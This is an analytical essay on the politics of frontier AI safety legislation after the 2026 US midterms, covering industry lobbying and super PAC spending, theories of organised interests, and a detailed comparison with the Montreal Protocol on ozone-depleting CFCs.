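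Election results can also divide Congress without changing anyone's mind. Safety groups had backed candidates from both parties to keep the issue from becoming tied to one of them, but Gage notes that most of the Republicans they backed lost. The Republicans who lost their seats often came from competitive districts, where members have the most reason to work with the other party. One was Gabe Evans of Colorado, who had sponsored the House bill on data centres' electricity costs.

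Republicans could draw the opposite lesson and become more sceptical about AI. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had "booster" scores, but this is weak evidence that voters punished them for supporting the industry, because most House Republicans support it. If NOTUS's figure of about 70% applied to House Republicans, a random group of 15 would include 10 or 11 boosters on average, and 13 or more about one time in eight. The two outlets define support differently, so this is only a rough check. Democrats also gained seats almost everywhere, and few voters had put AI first.

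The new Democratic majority in the Senate also needs Republican votes. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Senate seats that changed hands. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats before, so seven gains would give them 54. If Democrats spend two years campaigning on AI as a Republican failure, they will still need about six Republican votes to pass a frontier safety bill.

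The local votes on data centres are the best reason to think that AI won't divide the parties as climate did. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the Newsweek event Mills reported on that Democrats and Republicans voted in much the same way in areas that restricted data centres. Governors Greg Abbott, the Texas Republican who lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Pennsylvania Democrat who won, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

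A ballot measure, however, has no party label. A Republican in Ohio can vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat or contradicting a Republican senator, which isn't possible in a congressional election. These voters were also judging a building near their homes, which they could assess without much help from party leaders. They can't assess the risk of a frontier model escaping control in the same way, so cues from party leaders are likely to matter more on that issue.

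The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that more people in both parties opposed data centres than supported them, but opposition was already 19 points higher among Democrats. The parties were similarly divided in 2001 on whether people cause global warming, with a gap of 20 points, though majorities of both still said that people cause it.

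## Organised interests and money in AI politics

Even if the parties stay close together on AI safety, the companies that a law would regulate might still stop it. On this view, organised interests are the main obstacle, and more awareness would change little because most voters already want rules and the companies have the lobbyists and the money. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO. Not all of the money is on that side, but the idea that organised interests can block laws most voters want has a long history in economics and political science.

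### Why a few companies can out-organise everyone else

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each of them benefits whether or not they help. Small groups with a lot at stake have this problem much less.

Suppose a safety law would cost five AI companies $200 million each and be worth $30 to each of 340 million Americans, so that its total benefit would be about ten times its total cost. If a $10 million lobbying campaign cut the law's chances of passing by 10 percentage points, it would save each company $20 million on average, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. Raising the law's chances by 10 points would be worth only $3 on average to each citizen, which hardly justifies the time it takes to make a phone call.

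Even though everybody has so much to lose from extinction, people who consider only their own interests have little reason to donate to a campaign for a law that would reduce the risk. Suppose the law is worth $100,000 to a woman because it makes her own death less likely, and $10 million of campaigning would raise its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. Giving $100 would raise that chance by one in a million, which is worth 10 cents to her. Future generations have even more at stake and can't give anything.

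Olson allowed for groups in which one member cares enough, and is rich enough, to pay for everyone. AI safety has some groups like this. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes a set of safety groups that have been well funded for years, partly by the philanthropy Coefficient Giving.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who pays and who benefits.

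| | A few people benefit | Benefits are widely spread |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics, such as labour law | Entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety |
| **Costs are widely spread** | Client politics, such as farm subsidies | Majoritarian politics, such as state pensions |

A frontier AI safety law is mostly similar to a car safety law. Olson's argument suggests that such laws should almost never pass, yet Congress passed many of them in the 1960s and 1970s. Wilson attributed this to skilled campaigners or politicians, who can arouse the public and put the industry on the defensive. In 1966 senators learned that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, who had written a book about dangerous cars. Congress passed a car safety law that year.

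Federal preemption of state AI laws looks more like client politics, because a few developers would benefit and everyone else would bear any added risk. Some investors argue that safety rules are also client politics because they protect established companies from new competitors. That worry is reasonable in general, but California's SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers.

### Does public attention weaken business?

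Wilson's account gives public attention a large role. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper went further and argued that public attention is what mainly determines how much power companies have. He wrote that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow takeover law, so politicians deferred to managers' expertise, and managers who organised generally got the rules they wanted. Managers had much more trouble over executive pay, which angers voters. Culpepper attributes managers' influence to their lobbying and to this deference, and explicitly not to campaign donations.

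If Culpepper is right, corporate lobbying works partly because public attention is low. A campaign that drew public attention to AI safety would then also weaken the influence of the companies opposing it, so the awareness claim and the lobbying explanation could both be true.

But the theory is about salience, and AI campaigners have mostly raised awareness. Hardly anyone calls AI the country's most important problem, so companies may have lost little of their advantage so far. Salience also varies from one AI question to another. Voters can be furious about a data centre and have no opinion on which models a safety bill should cover.

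Culpepper (2021) returned to the theory ten years later in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, after populist parties had made politics much noisier, and concluded that quiet deals had survived because the public can only pay attention to a few issues at once. Business also sometimes won when the public was paying attention. Swiss companies united against a popular vote on inheritance tax, presented the tax as a threat to small firms, and helped to turn the public against it. British banks did worse after the financial crisis. Once it was clear that the government would impose reforms, each bank worried about its own position, and a government can play divided companies off against one another.

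Companies also have an advantage that doesn't depend on lobbying, because governments want their investment. By one account, AI companies have produced most of the recent gains in American share prices. British ministers worried about making the country less attractive to AI companies, and they could have had that worry without being lobbied. More public attention would give them a reason to accept the economic cost, but it wouldn't remove that cost.

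### Do ordinary Americans have any influence?

The best-known evidence for the power of organised interests is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, whose data Enns later reanalysed. For each of the 1,779 proposed policy changes, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also measured how interest groups lined up:

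Alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of powerful groups in favour and O is the number opposed, counting each lukewarm group as half. Because of the logarithm, the second group to join a side changes the score more than the eleventh does. If five groups strongly oppose a change and none support it, the score is −ln 6, or about −1.8.

The table shows how a proposal's estimated chances changed with support from each of the three, while the other two stayed neutral.

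| Whose support changes | Chance of adoption, low support | Chance of adoption, high support |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income Americans | About 30% | About 30% |
| Affluent Americans | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

On these figures, what people in the middle wanted made almost no difference. The model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so most of what decided these cases was not in the model.

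Other researchers soon pointed out that the middle and the affluent mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes mattered. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the rich win* found that the two groups agreed more than 90% of the time. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time, but there were fewer than 178 such cases. The margin of error is therefore about 7 points either way, so the affluent's small lead could easily be due to chance. Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* found that even where the two groups' support differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had listened only to the middle.

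Gilens and Page had an answer to part of this criticism. They used the term "democracy by coincidence" for middle-income people getting what they want only because richer people want it too, which would end whenever the two groups disagreed. Still, the replies seriously weaken the claim that ordinary people have no influence, as does Enns's 2026 reanalysis, which found that the views of the public as a whole had a strong effect on policy.

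Interest groups still mattered in Enns's reanalysis, since the dispute was about the relative influence of middle-income and affluent people. A typical issue involved about twice as many business groups as mass-membership groups, though one business group seemed to have no more influence than one membership group. In cases where any groups took a position, most of them opposed the policy change 55% of the time and most supported it 36% of the time.

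### What lobbying money buys

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues tested whether the richer side usually wins lobbying fights. They drew a largely random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 people involved, and followed each issue for up to four years.

The side with more money won only about half the time. One reason is that large companies often worked alongside poorer groups and against other large companies. Having allies high up in government predicted success much better than having more money.

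Defending the status quo predicted success far better than money did. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues in four years. When it did, the change was usually substantial, as expected from the policy friction that Baumgartner and Bryan Jones had described.

Money may still influence policy in ways that this finding doesn't capture. Existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so a wealthy industry may only need to defend what it won years ago. An industry can also keep a proposal from becoming an issue, in which case the proposal wouldn't appear in the sample.

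AI allows a small test of the two explanations, because the industry's investors also want to change the law. Federal preemption of state AI laws was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove preemption from a bill, and later versions have stalled alongside the safety bills. If money could buy federal laws, Congress should have passed preemption by now. The veto points that block new federal duties on AI companies have also blocked preemption.

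### How much AI companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up nearly 70%, and Anthropic spent $3.1 million, up more than 330%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, which already exceeded Anthropic's total for 2025.

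Spending rose again over the summer. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. Sources differ on Nvidia's spending in the second quarter. POGO's percentages imply about $2.9 million, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that Nvidia had spent less than Anthropic's total of about $2 million.

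Older technology companies spend much more on lobbying than newer ones. Meta alone spent $5.9 million from July to September (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company spent $50.9 million in 2025. That was about 1% of all federal lobbying, which Bloomberg Government put at roughly $5.3 billion.

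Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168% more than three years before. But this includes anyone who reported AI as a subject even once. Only 30% of them worked for software companies, and the rest worked for hospitals, banks, film studios, arms manufacturers and others. A hospital's lobbyist who asks how Medicare will pay for AI scans is not opposing safety tests on frontier models. Nobody has separated out the lobbying against rules on extinction risk, and the totals are a poor guide to it because some of Anthropic's lobbying is for more regulation.

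### Two networks of super PACs

Organised interests lobby officeholders and use super PACs to influence who gets elected. Two networks dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 elections.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, together with his wife. Curi reports that Brockman later dropped plans for a second $25 million gift, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

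Public First, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, wants stronger safeguards. Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reports that the group's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by June and that Anthropic has given it $40 million. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Such a condition has a limited effect, because the gift can pay for other work and free other donors' money for campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) shows that the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in a single reporting period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money.

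Their biggest fight was over the primary for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. This makes sense in Wilson's terms, since laws of this kind depend on a few determined politicians, and defeating one could deter others. Public First and other safety groups spent about $19 million supporting Bores. He came second to Micah Lasher on 23 June.

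Bores, the candidate Leading the Future opposed, lost to Lasher, but the group got little for its money. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same rules. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks started.

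This is little comfort to the safety groups, which outspent their opponents by more than two to one and still lost. But the race does show that frightening politicians is expensive when someone else will pay to defend them.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from under $50 million to $250 million. The largest comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) by Molly White, a technology writer who runs a tracker of election spending, and includes about $170 million spent by the cryptocurrency industry. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports White's figure for AI alone. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts donations, whether or not the groups had spent them.

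| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $48 million | Spending by safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October | Curi |
| Over $63 million | Spending by Public First | Its own account |
| $72.3 million | Federal election spending by AI-focused super PACs, to 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 seats in Congress | Stan |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |
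| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

The $72.3 million comes from the newsletter *Transformer*, whose tracker collects reports to the Federal Election Commission. It includes $44.4 million from all the groups that favour regulation, so at least $18.6 million of what Public First says it spent must be missing. This is most likely because federal reports leave out races for state office and many adverts about issues. Public First advertised in the race for governor of Florida, for example. The total also leaves out most of Meta's and Google's election money, which went into state races.

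### Did the industry lose the midterms?

After the election, Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn their spending into victories. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. The super PACs' poor results alone do not show that voters punished the industry or that its money no longer matters.

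Win rates don't show whether super PAC spending changes election results, because super PACs can choose candidates who would have won anyway. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network boasted of winning about 92% of its races. It had won all 74 where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Similarly, in the early primaries, the Republican arm of the AI group Leading the Future spent more than $1.2 million on two candidates who won easily, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

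White found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing total was cryptocurrency money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio. According to White's race-by-race figures, AI groups spent only about $7 million of that total, including nearly $1 million from Public First.

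AI groups spent little on the contests that decided who controls Congress. The two big networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it for or against Bores. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The groups may have avoided these races because they knew how unpopular AI had become, which would itself be a sign of weakness. Whatever the reason, there are very few races from which to judge the effect of their spending.

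In those races, a candidate's party predicted the result better than the source of the money did. Gage names 13 candidates the two networks supported, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so most of these Republicans would probably have lost whatever anyone spent. In one Florida district the networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. Two other groups that want to make AI money "toxic" can claim that all 11 of their targets lost. Both count the same Ohio senator, so the targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. The swing to the Democrats can't explain the defeat of the tenth, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez.

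The AI industry's most embarrassing result was in South Carolina. Leading the Future spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, by different counts, supporting a Republican senator who lost to a Democrat who had attacked her over data centres. Democrats rarely win Senate races in South Carolina, but they also won in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists no AI money.

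Many voters had no way of knowing that a race involved AI. Jenkins reports that most adverts from technology companies' super PACs don't discuss AI, based on a library of more than 175 of them. A viewer who saw an advert about immigration and voted against the candidate it favoured wasn't rejecting the AI industry.

Safety groups and their allies supplied 61% of the spending in *Transformer*'s tracker. This is the main problem with Steinhauser's complaint, though he was also counting lobbying and public relations. The safety groups had been well behind in fundraising in July, and Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent.

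The election is therefore weak evidence that voters turned against the industry's candidates because of AI, but better evidence that the industry couldn't protect its allies. This matters because much of the spending was meant as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, started giving to candidates open to regulation because he feared that such warnings would silence them. A legislator considering sponsoring a safety bill now has less to fear than a year ago. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can count the legislators who had kept quiet.

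### Who shapes the text of a bill

Losing elections may do little to weaken the companies' lobbying. Culpepper attributes their influence to knowing more than legislators about a subject that few voters follow, rather than to donations, and they still have that advantage. Companies also increased their lobbying over the summer, as the public was turning against them.

The drafting of a frontier AI bill is well suited to quiet politics. The bill's effect can depend on the training cost at which a model counts as "frontier", whether the rules cover models that companies use only internally, or how long developers have to comply. Changing one number can exempt a company and still allow the sponsor to announce a safety law.

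Industry lobbying may have helped weaken New York's RAISE Act. Legislators voted in public for a bill that banned releasing dangerous models. Six months later, while technology companies were pressing for changes, the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The governor may have had other reasons, including a wish to match California's law. The law got weaker even though public awareness of AI risk had grown since the vote.

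The election changes who the lobbyists have to persuade. Democrats will chair the committees from January, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will be in the House. Baumgartner and colleagues found that allies in government mattered more than money, so these changes may be the safety groups' most useful gains, even if their spending didn't decide most of the races. The groups' losses among Republicans matter too, since a bill will need Republican votes in the Senate.

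Disagreements between the companies could also help, because a legislator who hears from one developer that a safety test is impossible can ask a rival that already runs it. This works only where the companies differ. Anthropic disagrees with OpenAI's backers about state laws and transparency, but any frontier developer, including Anthropic, would lose money under a rule that limited how fast its models could improve. The SAFE AI Act draft contains such a limit. If the limit survives the committees in 2027, organised interests are a weaker constraint than Olson's theory suggests.

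## The ozone agreement and the part industry played

Companies sometimes support limits on their own products. In September 1986 DuPont, an American company and the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), came out in favour of worldwide limits on them. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs. According to UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion 2022* (2022), countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the substances banned under the treaty.

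People who want a treaty on some other global danger cite the ozone agreement more often than any other case. It only partly supports the claim that raising public awareness leads to policy action. Many alarmed Americans stopped buying CFC spray cans, but that was about ten years before the treaty, and the public in most other countries took little interest.

### From spray cans to a treaty

CFCs were cheap, didn't burn and weren't poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foam and, above all, aerosol sprays. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up unchanged into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground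 and more people would get skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed any of this in the atmosphere.

The American public reacted within months. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that legislators in a dozen states introduced bills in 1975, Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York required warning labels. That June the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large companies followed. DuPont replied that the theory was unproven and that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans, but consumers cut their demand for aerosols by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007).

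Richard Benedick, who later led the American negotiators, wrote that the market for CFC sprays collapsed "even before there was any government regulation" (Benedick's 2001 address). He is right about federal rules, but he gives shoppers slightly too much credit, since Oregon had already acted and big brands were withdrawing the sprays themselves. Giving up spray cans was also easy because, as Sunstein points out, they aren't central to anybody's life.

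In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. In 1978 the agency banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols. Public alarm led to a binding national rule in four years, without proof of harm.

Attention then faded, much as Downs would have predicted. Maxwell and Briscoe write that when the EPA proposed regulating other uses of CFCs in 1980, the public and the media had lost interest because the spray cans were gone. But other things changed too. Science News' *Ozone Depletion* (1982) carried the headline "Estimates Halved", and reports from the National Academy of Sciences soon put the likely ozone loss at 2–4%, down from 10–15%. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Because these changes overlapped,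 nobody can say how much of the lull came from public boredom.

The earlier alarm left the EPA with a legal duty to act, because in 1980 the agency had formally found that CFCs from refrigerators and other products endangered the public. When it didn't act, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the settlement required the agency to decide on domestic CFC production by 1986.

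Meanwhile, in international talks from 1983, the United States asked other countries to ban CFC aerosols, which would have cost Americans almost nothing because their country had already banned them. European governments refused. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to research and "appropriate" measures, but not to any cuts in CFCs.

Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica each spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed hard to believe. American and Japanese satellites had missed the loss because their software rejected readings that low as errors. Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a "hole" drew public attention that a declining trend never could have. But Mazur, who studied American news coverage of global environmental hazards, dates the prominent coverage to 1987–90, after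 a long period of inattention. Much of that coverage therefore came during or after the final talks, too late to explain why DuPont acted in 1986.

That June, two DuPont scientists calculated the effects of continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario. In September, an alliance of CFC producers and users accepted international controls, and DuPont then did the same. DuPont said it saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels, but thought it "prudent to limit" worldwide emissions because nobody could say how much growth was safe. It added that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if somebody provided the incentives.

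### Benedick's account of the negotiations

Formal negotiations began in December 1986. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick's Senate testimony (2005), described the European Community as the main opponent of controls. The Community relied largely on data from a few chemical companies, whose executives often sat on official delegations. The Americans once came across a Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Most other governments and peoples were "unaware or indifferent", and an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

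American opinion did matter at one point in 1987, when officials in the Reagan administration tried to reverse the country's position and remove Benedick. They suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists, the media and the public ridiculed the idea. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging the president to seek an immediate freeze on these chemicals, a cut of at least half, and eventually their virtual elimination. Reagan then personally confirmed the strong position.

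Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its 50% cut was a compromise between the 95% cut the Americans had proposed and the freeze the Europeans preferred.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. Most scientists regarded it as an anomaly that might have a natural cause, and thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. While delegates negotiated in Montreal, researchers were flying a converted spy plane over Antarctica to look for chlorine. Preliminary results came out two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were responsible and found that ozone had already thinned over North America, Europe and China. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

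Benedick credits science above all. His firsthand account of the negotiations is valuable, but he had insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the danger, so he has some motive to believe that sober evidence won the argument.

### Why did it succeed?

Public pressure explains the 1978 aerosol ban well but the 1987 treaty much less well. Countries with indifferent publics also joined the treaty, which one would not expect if public pressure had been decisive.

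But the consumer revolt of 1975 had a slower effect, by weakening DuPont's CFC business. Losing the aerosol market left American producers with too many factories, and they couldn't raise CFC prices in real terms for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the US aerosol ban, while their European rivals kept selling to spray-can makers. So by 1986 DuPont had less to lose from limits on CFCs, and good reason to want its competitors under the same rules.

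Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) stresses scientific assessments, in which a large group of scientists jointly state what is known. Individual findings had not ended the dispute, because each side could cite the ones it liked. In 1986 NASA and the World Meteorological Organization published a review by about 150 scientists from several countries, which concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. After that, governments could no longer easily say that unlimited growth was safe, though they could still say that the hole was unexplained. The timing fits this account, since DuPont's scientists used similar models that summer. But such an assessment supports a limit on growth and doesn't explain why governments agreed to cut use by half. Sunstein quotes Parson as crediting that cut to a group of activist American officials who held to an extreme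 position for months.

Maxwell and Briscoe give the main role to commercial interest. The old CFCs earned DuPont little. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large firms had the skill to make them. But no customer would pay that price while the old chemicals were legal, so only governments could create the market. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs (an invented figure), a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or less than 4%. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, a DuPont manager later said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

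Profit alone does not explain DuPont's position, because it would have led the company to press for deep cuts early, and DuPont wanted 20 or 30 years for the transition. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, reports that on 4 March 1988, six months after Montreal, the company's chairman wrote to senators that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, after the international panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In Maxwell and Briscoe's fuller account, which better explains these events, DuPont expected strict American rules whatever it did, and preferred weaker ones that also bound its competitors. The prospect of new profits made those rules easier to accept.

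Commercial interest is a more convincing explanation for what happened after 1987. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, shows that what governments considered feasible depended on what companies had ready. DuPont committed more than $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Governments' positions also came to reflect their own companies' products. DuPont expanded production of interim substitutes that still did some damage to ozone, while its British rival ICI moved faster to chemicals that did none. By the early 1990s, most European governments wanted an early end to some of the interim substitutes, while the United States was more cautious about ending them.

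Sunstein's explanation is that the treaty was an extraordinary bargain for the United States. He compares the EPA's estimates for Montreal with estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The figures below cover only the United States and are in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for Montreal, 1990 dollars for Kyoto). The last column is calculated from the other two.

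| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | $170 |
| Montreal's cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | $65 |
| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 | 4 cents |
| Kyoto's cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 | Nothing |

Most of the benefits the EPA estimated for the Montreal Protocol come from preventing more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Any estimate that far ahead is uncertain, but even if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs. A similar study by the president's economic advisers helped settle the argument inside the administration in 1987.

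The Kyoto half of the comparison is more open to dispute. Magraw (2008) objects that cost-benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to climate change, which involves a much broader set of activities. Sunstein argues only that officials believed something like the figures, and doesn't endorse them himself.

Britain is harder for his theory to explain. Its people were also at risk of skin cancer, yet its government resisted controls for years. The difference was ICI, which exported a lot of CFCs and had influence with the government. So even when controls would benefit a country overall, its government may not support them while a major producer expects to lose.

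The steps had different causes. Public alarm led to the aerosol ban. DuPont shifted because of the 1986 assessment, the threat of American regulation and the hope of new markets. The cost-benefit study helped Reagan to choose, and by 1990 governments had both firm evidence and substitutes on the way. The best argument for awareness is that the later steps depended on the first. Without the alarm of the 1970s, Congress would probably not have passed the 1977 clause, and probably no one would have been in a position to sue the EPA. However, attention was low when DuPont, the crucial company, changed its position, which is the best argument against awareness.

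### What made the treaty last

The United States could have cut its own CFCs profitably, but that would not have saved the ozone layer. According to figures Sunstein cites, uncontrolled use would have destroyed half the layer by 2100. The loss would still have been 49% if the United States had acted alone, because production elsewhere was expected to grow, compared with 1.2% under the treaty. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that rich countries were already cutting back and needed the agreement mainly to stop poorer ones from starting production.

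The treaty dealt with this partly through trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to stop exporting to them. A country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers, and staying out became more expensive as more countries joined.

The protocol also required members to base later decisions on regular expert reviews. NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, lists scientific assessments in 1988, 1989, 1991 and 1994. Members could then tighten the limits on substances the protocol already covered without negotiating a new treaty. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that two thirds of them could vote for an "adjustment", which became binding on all members, including those who had voted against it, six months after formal notice. A promise to halve CFC use by 1999 thus became a promise by developed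 countries to end it by 1996, which few governments would have signed in 1987.

Poorer countries got extra time, and from 1990 a fund paid for their switch to other chemicals. At its third meeting, the fund's executive committee rejected every work programme that the agencies running the projects had submitted. DeSombre's subtitle calls the case "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular". She notes that the treaty benefited from some lucky features of CFCs and still had problems, including a black market in banned chemicals.

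### Is AI enough like CFCs?

For the comparison to hold, AI would need to share at least four of those lucky features.

Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer before they had seen much damage, but they had a chemical mechanism that worked in the laboratory, and instruments could track ozone loss. Testers can measure whether an AI model evades human oversight or helps with a weapon, but there is no accepted way to estimate the chance of extinction from the results. Waiting for clearer evidence could still be dangerous. Benedick told the Senate that chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled with no visible effect on ozone before the layer began to collapse each spring. If AI has a similar threshold, a long run of harmless models would be little evidence that later ones will be safe.

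Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, because training a model can cost more than $100 million in computing. But a finished model is a computer file, which is far easier for a thief to copy than a chemical plant is.

Whether AI has an affordable substitute depends on what a law requires. Safety tests and outside audits would add to the cost of AI, but people could still buy it, just as they could still buy a refrigerator with a more expensive coolant. A halt to more capable models would leave companies without an easy substitute, because the capability customers pay for is also what makes the models dangerous.

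Finally, some firms must stand to gain from common rules. AI looks more promising in this respect than the theory of concentrated interests would suggest. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both said in September 2026 that AI companies must slow down, and a rule that bound every developer would let each slow down without losing ground to the others. A company with a cheap way to make models safer would also profit from a law requiring it, which could produce what Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy". However, frontier models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas CFCs were a mature, marginal business for a company that sold many other things.

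An optimist can point out that ozone campaigners started with an unproven theory, a hostile industry and little attention from most of the world. They won a modest American rule, the 1978 aerosol ban. The threat of more such rules changed what companies wanted, and in less than three years countries strengthened a treaty that only halved CFC use into a complete phase-out. On this view, California's weak law on frontier AI could be the equivalent of the aerosol ban.

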